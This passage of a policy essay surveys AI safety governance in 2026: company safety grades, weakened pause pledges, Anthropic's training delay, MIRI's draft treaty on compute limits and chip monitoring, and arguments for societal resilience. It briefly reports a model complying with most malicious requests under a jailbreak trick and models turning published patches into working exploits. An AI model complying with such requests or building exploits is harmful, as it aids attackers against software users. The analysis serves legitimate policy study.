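No one has a proven safe design for advanced AI yet, so nobody can measure how many developers would adopt one. The closest evidence is how developers treat existing safety practices. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies. It used 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, including Russell, graded the companies, and FLI averaged the grades.

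| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F |

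All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index can read the same published safety research, yet the highest score is eight times the lowest. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Between the two editions, one company's overall grade rose and four fell. Some grades may have fallen because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

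The grades are rough because FLI relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, could not verify their claims, and often could not distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. Only five companies answered its survey. Two indicators also reward companies for completing that survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though a careful company could disagree with that call.

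The retreat from earlier promises is better evidence because it depends less on the graders' opinions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause on their own if their AI approached certain danger limits. FLI found that all four had since weakened or dropped these pledges, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Rodriguez notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. The race model predicts this behaviour. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

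Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller safety frameworks, which set out how a company will assess and manage the risks of its models. But they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, so it is hard to know how much they would have done voluntarily. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations of all kinds are adopting responsible AI policies, but that these efforts lag behind the use of AI.

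Finished models also differ in safety. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The models tested are now old, and the testers work for a government that sees China as a rival. Better safety training by DeepSeek would have helped only partly, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

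Anthropic, the company FLI ranked highest, looked less impressive to reviewers who saw confidential material. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. An index based mostly on public evidence may therefore be too generous, and a low risk that depends on limited abilities won't last as models improve.

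### Anthropic's six-week delay

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had said they would support slowing or pausing AI development under some conditions. FLI observed that they would do so only if companies in several countries stopped at the same time, and that none had committed to going first. Then, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

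According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. It is moving technical staff to safety work and setting up computers that better protect its model's parameters from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using each new advanced model to help develop its successors.

The delay will probably do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or roughly an hour and a half for each day of delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

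The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland expects that if developers kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result is not independent confirmation.

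By comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 percent cap on the compute that AI companies use to make AI more capable would delay an explosion in AI's abilities by about a year. No company could do this alone, because independent auditors would have to check how the companies used their chips.

Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve alignment and security, and the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure either. If its staff find a serious flaw in the company's alignment methods during the six weeks, the delay could be worth much more than the estimate suggests. Better protection against theft would also help keep a powerful model away from less careful developers.

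A leader's delay may slow its followers too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. They do this partly by training on the answers of American models. But ChinaTalk considers a slowdown by the whole American industry. If Anthropic alone holds back its models, Chinese developers can still learn from OpenAI's and Google's.

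Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which might encourage other companies to be careful. However, Tech Trenches points out that many index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. In its October prospectus, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the announcement was only partly new.

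Outsiders have no good way to check how much Anthropic gave up. Nobody else saw the original schedule, and the company will decide for itself when its safety work is good enough. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replies that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Even the sceptical writer at Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

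Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the race model, a leader can likewise use its lead to work on safety but has to stop before a rival catches up. If so, Anthropic can delay by weeks or months, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

Supporters of Anthropic's approach argue that things would be worse if Anthropic stopped alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if another company does. On those odds, if someone is going to develop it quickly anyway, it is better for Anthropic to stay in the race. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, nobody stops. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence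 encourages others to race, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place.

Companies could slow down for longer if they did it together, because none would fall behind the others. But agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public calls for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. The claim may fail, but it gives companies a reason to avoid even discussing a joint slowdown. A company can still legally slow down alone, but that would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

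Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Many people who build AI seem to agree. In an open letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal means of slowing everyone down together.

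## The case for controls on illicit development, and how they would work

Persuasion, inexpensive safety methods and strong defences can all reduce the danger from unsafe AI projects, but none of them reaches every builder. If one such project could do irreparable harm, and nobody can count on defenders to contain it, development controls are needed to find the projects that persuasion misses and stop them before they finish.

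In the earlier example of ten unsafe projects, inspectors who shut down nine in time would raise humanity's chance of surviving the year from about 35 percent to 90 percent. They wouldn't need to know how to align an AI, or which of the ten would have gone wrong.

Stopping people from building a dangerous AI is also easier than containing it afterwards. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no copy survives. A government that acts before a dangerous AI exists can concentrate on large data centres, whereas one that waits may have to watch small computers everywhere.

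### Buying time and keeping watch

Proposals differ in how long controls would last. The 2025 statement signed by tens of thousands of people calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which would give researchers time to work on beneficial AI. Russell's enforcement problem begins once that research succeeds, because someone would still have to stop Dr. Evil from ignoring the safe design. The AI police force that Turchin and colleagues propose would also have to operate permanently.

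The longer controls must last, the more likely they are to fail at some point. If enforcement has a 2 percent chance of failing in any year, it has about a 67 percent chance of holding for 20 years, but only a 13 percent chance of holding for a century. Permanent controls would therefore have to become more reliable over time, perhaps with the help of safe AI.

A temporary halt may still lead to permanent controls. The most detailed plan for a halt is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It suggests that governments might lift the halt, possibly after decades, once alignment researchers had succeeded for years and experts agreed that their methods worked. But the conditions it suggests also include strong controls on misuse and on the spread of AI, and a development project under worldwide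 monitoring. Presumably someone would then have to keep everyone else from building superintelligence outside that project.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would ban

The draft treaty has fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would make major decisions by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

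The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and forbids members to develop or deploy it. Nobody can reliably predict what an AI will be able to do before training it, so the draft sets its working limits on compute, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

| Training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
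| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approved methods only, American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, so the limit for new models would be lower than the compute used to train the best existing ones. Scher and colleagues compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

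Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

The number 16 is based on the speed of an H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles that speed, and chips that achieve half their maximum output, which brings it back to 989 trillion. At that rate, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach the ban in about 28 hours, which is why the draft requires continuous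 monitoring of large sites and not just occasional visits.

### Finding and watching the chips

Each country would have 120 days to locate its large clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. A big data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

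Sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, which by the same arithmetic would reach the training limit in about 12 days, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft relies on sales records, domestic police work and whistleblowers to find sites that intelligence agencies might miss.

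New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Two or three companies make most of the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to its declared site. If they couldn't monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

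Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing, mainly to tell whether they were training a new model or running an existing one. The draft suggests using on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Devices built into the chips might eventually make most inspection visits unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues expect that it would take two to five years to develop a version that could withstand a hostile government.

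### Cheats and non-members

A member that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve every such inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, the two leading developers of AI, could each block inspections of their own sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a stronger precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the suspected country no right to refuse, though no member has yet demanded such an inspection. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would have to rely heavily on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, whom the draft offers protection and asylum.

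Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, and might face sanctions. If there were credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on data centres. They would be a last resort, and a member taking them would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

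A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters as it left. Members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues include the threat of force because they think a partial halt would soon fail. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without wider enforcement, someone else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. But only members promise not to retaliate, so a nuclear-armed state that refused to join could treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war. The plan therefore depends on persuading every nuclear power to join.

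The threat could also serve as a pretext for an ordinary war. The draft forbids annexation and regime change, and the Executive Council would review each attack afterwards. But the council needs consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

### Restrictions on research

Limits on chips would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable AI with less compute. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, allow people to train it outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs, would remain legal.

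Small experiments are much harder to find than large data centres. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so anyone trying to advance AI would eventually need more chips to test ideas at larger scale, which would make them easier to detect.

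Governments could also keep track of the researchers with the relevant skills, who Scher estimates number in the thousands or tens of thousands. He lists 28 ways to help ensure that they comply, and ranks whistleblowers highest for uncovering secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Known AI companies could host full-time inspectors, as every American nuclear power plant has since 1978. An AI could also screen the companies' code and report only possible violations, which would help protect trade secrets. Some items on the list look much weaker. For example, it includes lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

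He guesses that making this research a crime would cut worldwide effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a decade under the ban would produce as much progress as five weeks to one year did before it. He calls the estimate speculative. It also concerns human researchers, while AI systems may do much or all of the work by the time an agreement takes effect. The threat of prison doesn't deter AI systems, and they are easy to copy and harder to find than people. But monitoring an AI closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person closely.

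### Hardware that runs only certified software

Russell has proposed building the control into hardware, so that powerful chips run only software that comes with evidence of its safety. Today a computer will run almost any program unless something identifies it as harmful. His proposal draws on a technique from the 1990s called proof-carrying code, in which a programmer supplies a mathematical proof that a program obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking such a proof is usually quick, even though finding one can be extremely hard.

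Certified hardware would stop Dr. Evil without anyone having to find him, as long as he couldn't get other chips. It would be a permanent control for use once people know how to build safe AI, but nobody can yet state the rules for advanced AI precisely enough, or prove that a large neural network obeys them.

A simpler version would run any model that an authority had approved, without requiring a proof. Scher includes this among his 28 mechanisms. It could work before anyone has a theory of safe AI, but a mistake by the authority would spread to every chip. Both versions would leave existing chips uncontrolled. AI chips typically last only a few years, so physically tracking the existing ones might be enough.

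Hardware could also make a treaty harder to abandon. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular permission from several countries to keep working. A country that withdrew would be unable to use its chips once the others stopped giving permission.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of restraint that doesn't need a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if one state seemed close to building an AI that could let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that each state would hold back because it expected this. The sabotage might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could go as far as bombing data centres. They call this Mutual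 Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They don't expect this threat to restrain terrorists, so they add a non-proliferation policy. Governments would track AI chips and protect the parameters of powerful models from theft, much as they guard the materials for nuclear weapons. The great powers could keep developing AI as long as none of them tried to dominate the rest, which makes the strategy much less restrictive than MIRI's draft.

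It also makes the strategy easier to misjudge. Rivals would need a shared idea of what counts as a bid for dominance and would have to recognise one in time. Unlike a missile launch, an AI's rapid improvement inside a data centre might not be visible from outside. An attack might also miss copies of the AI stored elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear what would provoke them and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to start a wider war. MIRI's draft keeps the threat of sabotage but adds agreed thresholds and inspections, which would give states less reason to attack on a guess.

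### The record of export controls and arms treaties

American limits on exporting AI chips to China are the closest existing test of chip controls. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips. The indictment describes $2.5 billion in orders through a company in Southeast Asia, with at least $510 million worth of servers diverted to China (AP, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October. He was accused of deceiving a US official who came to inspect servers that were already gone (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*,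 2026).

At $500,000 for 16 H100s, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100s, a thousand times as many as MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored in one place. The conversion is rough because a server's price covers more than its AI chips. Nothing suggests, either, that all the servers ended up together. Even so, a treaty could not guarantee much if it lost track of that many chips.

There have been other cases. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the arrest of a technology company owner accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* covers five prosecutions, and adds that the Commerce Department will require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with some exceptions. These are only the schemes that investigators found, so they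 don't show how many chips got through. Prosecution is also slow. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began in October 2023, nearly two and a half years before the charges, whereas inspectors enforcing a training limit might have only days to act.

American policy has been inconsistent too. On the same day in December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its advanced H200 chips to China and the Justice Department revealed a smuggling case, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). Still, a treaty should be easier to enforce than export controls, which aim to hold China back and so give the Chinese government little reason to help. Under MIRI's draft, China would be a member with its own inspectors and a strong interest in catching American violations. The smuggling cases are probably a better guide to how a country outside the agreement would behave.

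Nuclear safeguards have a better record. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining the treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated and left. Iraq was a member when it ran a secret weapons programme, whose extent inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The world has lived with these four additional nuclear powers, but a similar treaty on AI would fail if even one country built a dangerous system.

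The agency's inspectors have also needed intelligence from member states, which helped expose undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. Enforcement was harder still, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet cyberweapon, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Such attacks can set a programme back by destroying equipment that takes years to replace. An attack might also destroy an AI project's chips, but a copy of its model could survive on a drive.

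The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then expanded its secret programme into the largest in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many for a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

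This history supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers, but it took some fifteen years for one to come forward, while thousands of people kept the secret. It also weakens MIRI's expectation that determined intelligence agencies would notice any large secret effort. That expectation is more plausible for training, which needs big sites and rare equipment, as uranium enrichment does. Secret AI research is closer to the Soviet case, because skilled people can do much of it in ordinary buildings, and Scher thinks such research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes.

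### Objections to a halt

Many people doubt that governments would agree to this. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but think leaders would act if they understood the risk, since no government would accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction from any other technology. They suggest starting with hotlines and information exchanges, and adding limits later. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But those treaties limited weapons that neither side wanted to use, while a halt would require governments to give up a technology they expect to make them rich.

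Scher and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous, and because once a dangerous AI exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. This is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't settle how early. A halt that came decades too soon would needlessly delay medical and scientific advances.

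Some AI companies hope to use AI to solve alignment. If that works, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues think the plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now. They still call it an irresponsible gamble, because an early AI may be too weak to solve alignment and a stronger one may not be trustworthy. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer in case alignment proves hard.

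A ban might also leave AI to underground builders, as one reader of dynomight's post feared. But such builders would have far fewer chips, staff and investors, and no new models from leading companies to copy. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much Chinese developers gain by following American ones suggests that having no models to copy would hold underground builders back a lot. Still, Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of someone else's secret project and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

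Other critics fear that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They would give inspectors narrow powers and share control among several countries. Their comparison is convincing only if superintelligence is close, since the monitoring would begin at once.

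The draft also leaves the chips intact, so a country that broke the agreement could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time this takes to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they trust that monitoring and the threat of force would be enough.

### Law and diplomacy in late 2026

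Governments have so far agreed on much less. On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), they promised a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, and systems for sharing information and giving early warning. Neither the United States nor China was among these first signatories.

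According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers also committed to providing ways to interrupt their models, but the French presidency's statement included no timetable or penalties. Two weeks later, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles to sell in a country's market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That would give companies a reason to comply, but it would have little effect on anyone building AI without a product to sell.

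On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for an international framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wanted countries to establish it by next year. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, said his aim was not to stop innovation. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, both created in August 2025, but neither can forbid anything. The panel's preliminary report in July listed superintelligence that could become difficult to control among the risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

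Some national and regional rules are binding, but they don't limit how far AI development can go. The European Union requires developers to notify it when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and to assess and reduce the risks. MIRI's draft would ban training altogether at a tenth of that threshold. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In September, President Trump brought AI executives together to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as mainly self-regulation. No treaty limits the training of advanced AI, so "illicit development" in late 2026 mostly means breaking export controls or reporting rules.

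### Whether governments could lose the ability to act

Governments may decide to impose limits only after they have lost the means to enforce them. Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 developments that would make controls harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in training methods, new kinds of AI that need far less compute, the creation of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that can spread by itself. Six more would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips and chip factories to more places. He considers the other four reversible. One is the subversion of chip monitoring, and the rest are political: the influence of AI companies, governments' refusal to accept inspections, and their unwillingness to enforce the rules.

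If he is right, governments should protect their ability to track chips even before they want to restrict anything. A government may become willing to act after a frightening accident, but it would struggle to recover chips already scattered across the world. Barnett therefore recommends measures that fall well short of a halt. Governments would record where AI chips are and require new ones to confirm their location to work. They would keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspections, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Developers would have to report new capabilities and incidents, and the United States and China could start telling each other where their large data centres are.

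Barnett argues for acting now because he expects no clear warning before a point of no return. His ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and an organisation that already favours a halt has a reason to want the tools for one. Governments could also use location tracking for purposes other than safety. But several of the measures would be useful even to people who reject a halt, because any rule about how companies train AI needs a way to check compliance.

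It may already be too late to rely on monitoring training alone. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop another model that could directly cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic's models account for much of the recent speed-up in its AI development, the best models may already be close to meeting his definition. Governments would then also have to monitor how people use AI.

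MIRI's draft allows people to keep running existing models because the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. A halt signed today on the same terms would allow people to keep running GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it succeeded against AISI's hardest simulated network. To prevent that, the halt would have to include limits on running AI, which Scher and colleagues warned would require more invasive controls than limits on training.

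## The case for resilience instead of prohibition

Some people agree that a safe design won't stop careless or malicious builders, but doubt that controls can stop them for long either. They would rather make society resilient, so that it can withstand attacks that use AI and recover from them. If this worked well enough, dynomight's second builder could still build a dangerous AI, but it could no longer do irreparable harm.

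### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner accepts that AI may soon make it much easier to hack power grids or release new pathogens, that some people will try, and that a single success could kill millions. She doubts only the conclusion that governments must therefore keep such AI from spreading. She mainly criticizes the non-proliferation policy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to deny terrorists access to dangerous models indefinitely.

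Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced AI at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. Training frontier AI costs more every year, so regulators can concentrate on a few enormous data centres. A fixed capability is expensive to reach at first, but the cost then falls quickly, so regulators have to watch more and more people.

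She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner's alternative is to use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems, and plan how to recover from a major cyberattack. Software companies could build the best available AI into their security products before attackers have anything similar. Against pathogens, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs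 that work against many viruses. She says she is no expert in either field and that these are only sketches. Much of this needs no AI, so her plan is broader than using good AI to fight bad AI.

The buffer can start earlier if researchers forecast a capability before it arrives, and end later if developers delay its spread. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to secure their computers, and a new hacking ability spreads 6 months after it first appears. A forecast 6 months ahead would extend the buffer to 12 months, and holding back open-weight versions for another 6 months would give hospitals the full 18. Toner therefore supports some limits on access, as long as they are temporary and people use the time to prepare.

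*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar argument a year earlier. It points out that limiting the development and spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper recommends also reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread, by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them and repairing the damage.

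Anthropic tried something close to Toner's plan in 2026. In April it gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a publicly available model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

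Five months is enough to find many flaws but not necessarily to protect the software's users. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, sometimes before users receive it. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

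### An older case against a ban

In *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, responded to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted people to give up the technologies that could lead to human-level AI. McGinnis thought nobody could verify such a ban. A nuclear bomb requires a limited set of technologies and a lot of equipment, but there are many possible routes to AI, and he wrote that research on it "can be done in a garage".

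McGinnis also expected governments to cheat on a ban, because AI would bring military advantages. He argued that if the United States alone gave up AI, hostile states would have more reason to develop it. Joy had suggested an oath for scientists, like the Hippocratic oath. McGinnis replied that many would refuse to take it, that governments would not let their scientists keep it, and that even a sincere scientist couldn't tell in advance which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI.

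The garage argument is now weaker for the most advanced models, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can count. It is stronger for research, since Scher found that many advances need only a few chips. It may also apply to the fixed capabilities that worry Toner, if they become cheap enough.

McGinnis wanted the government to fund friendly AI. He thought officials knew too little to write rules for it, or even to define it well enough to offer a prize, so he proposed that panels of computer and cognitive scientists choose the most promising projects, as the US National Institutes of Health does for medical research. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results. A friendly AI with a head start in computing power could then help find ways to prevent dangers from other AIs. It could also warn society about other new technologies, which is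 a form of resilience.

This plan avoids having to verify a ban, but it relies on the friendly AI staying ahead. McGinnis acknowledged that success was not guaranteed. He was probably too confident that AI's indifference to human welfare would be easy to fix, because he assumed people would program human values into it. Today's developers instead have to train a model and then test whether it behaves as they hoped.

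### How far behind open-weight models are

When a company releases an open-weight model, everyone else gets its abilities without paying to train it. People can use closed models only through the developer. The time by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of the adaptation buffer when nobody restricts releases.

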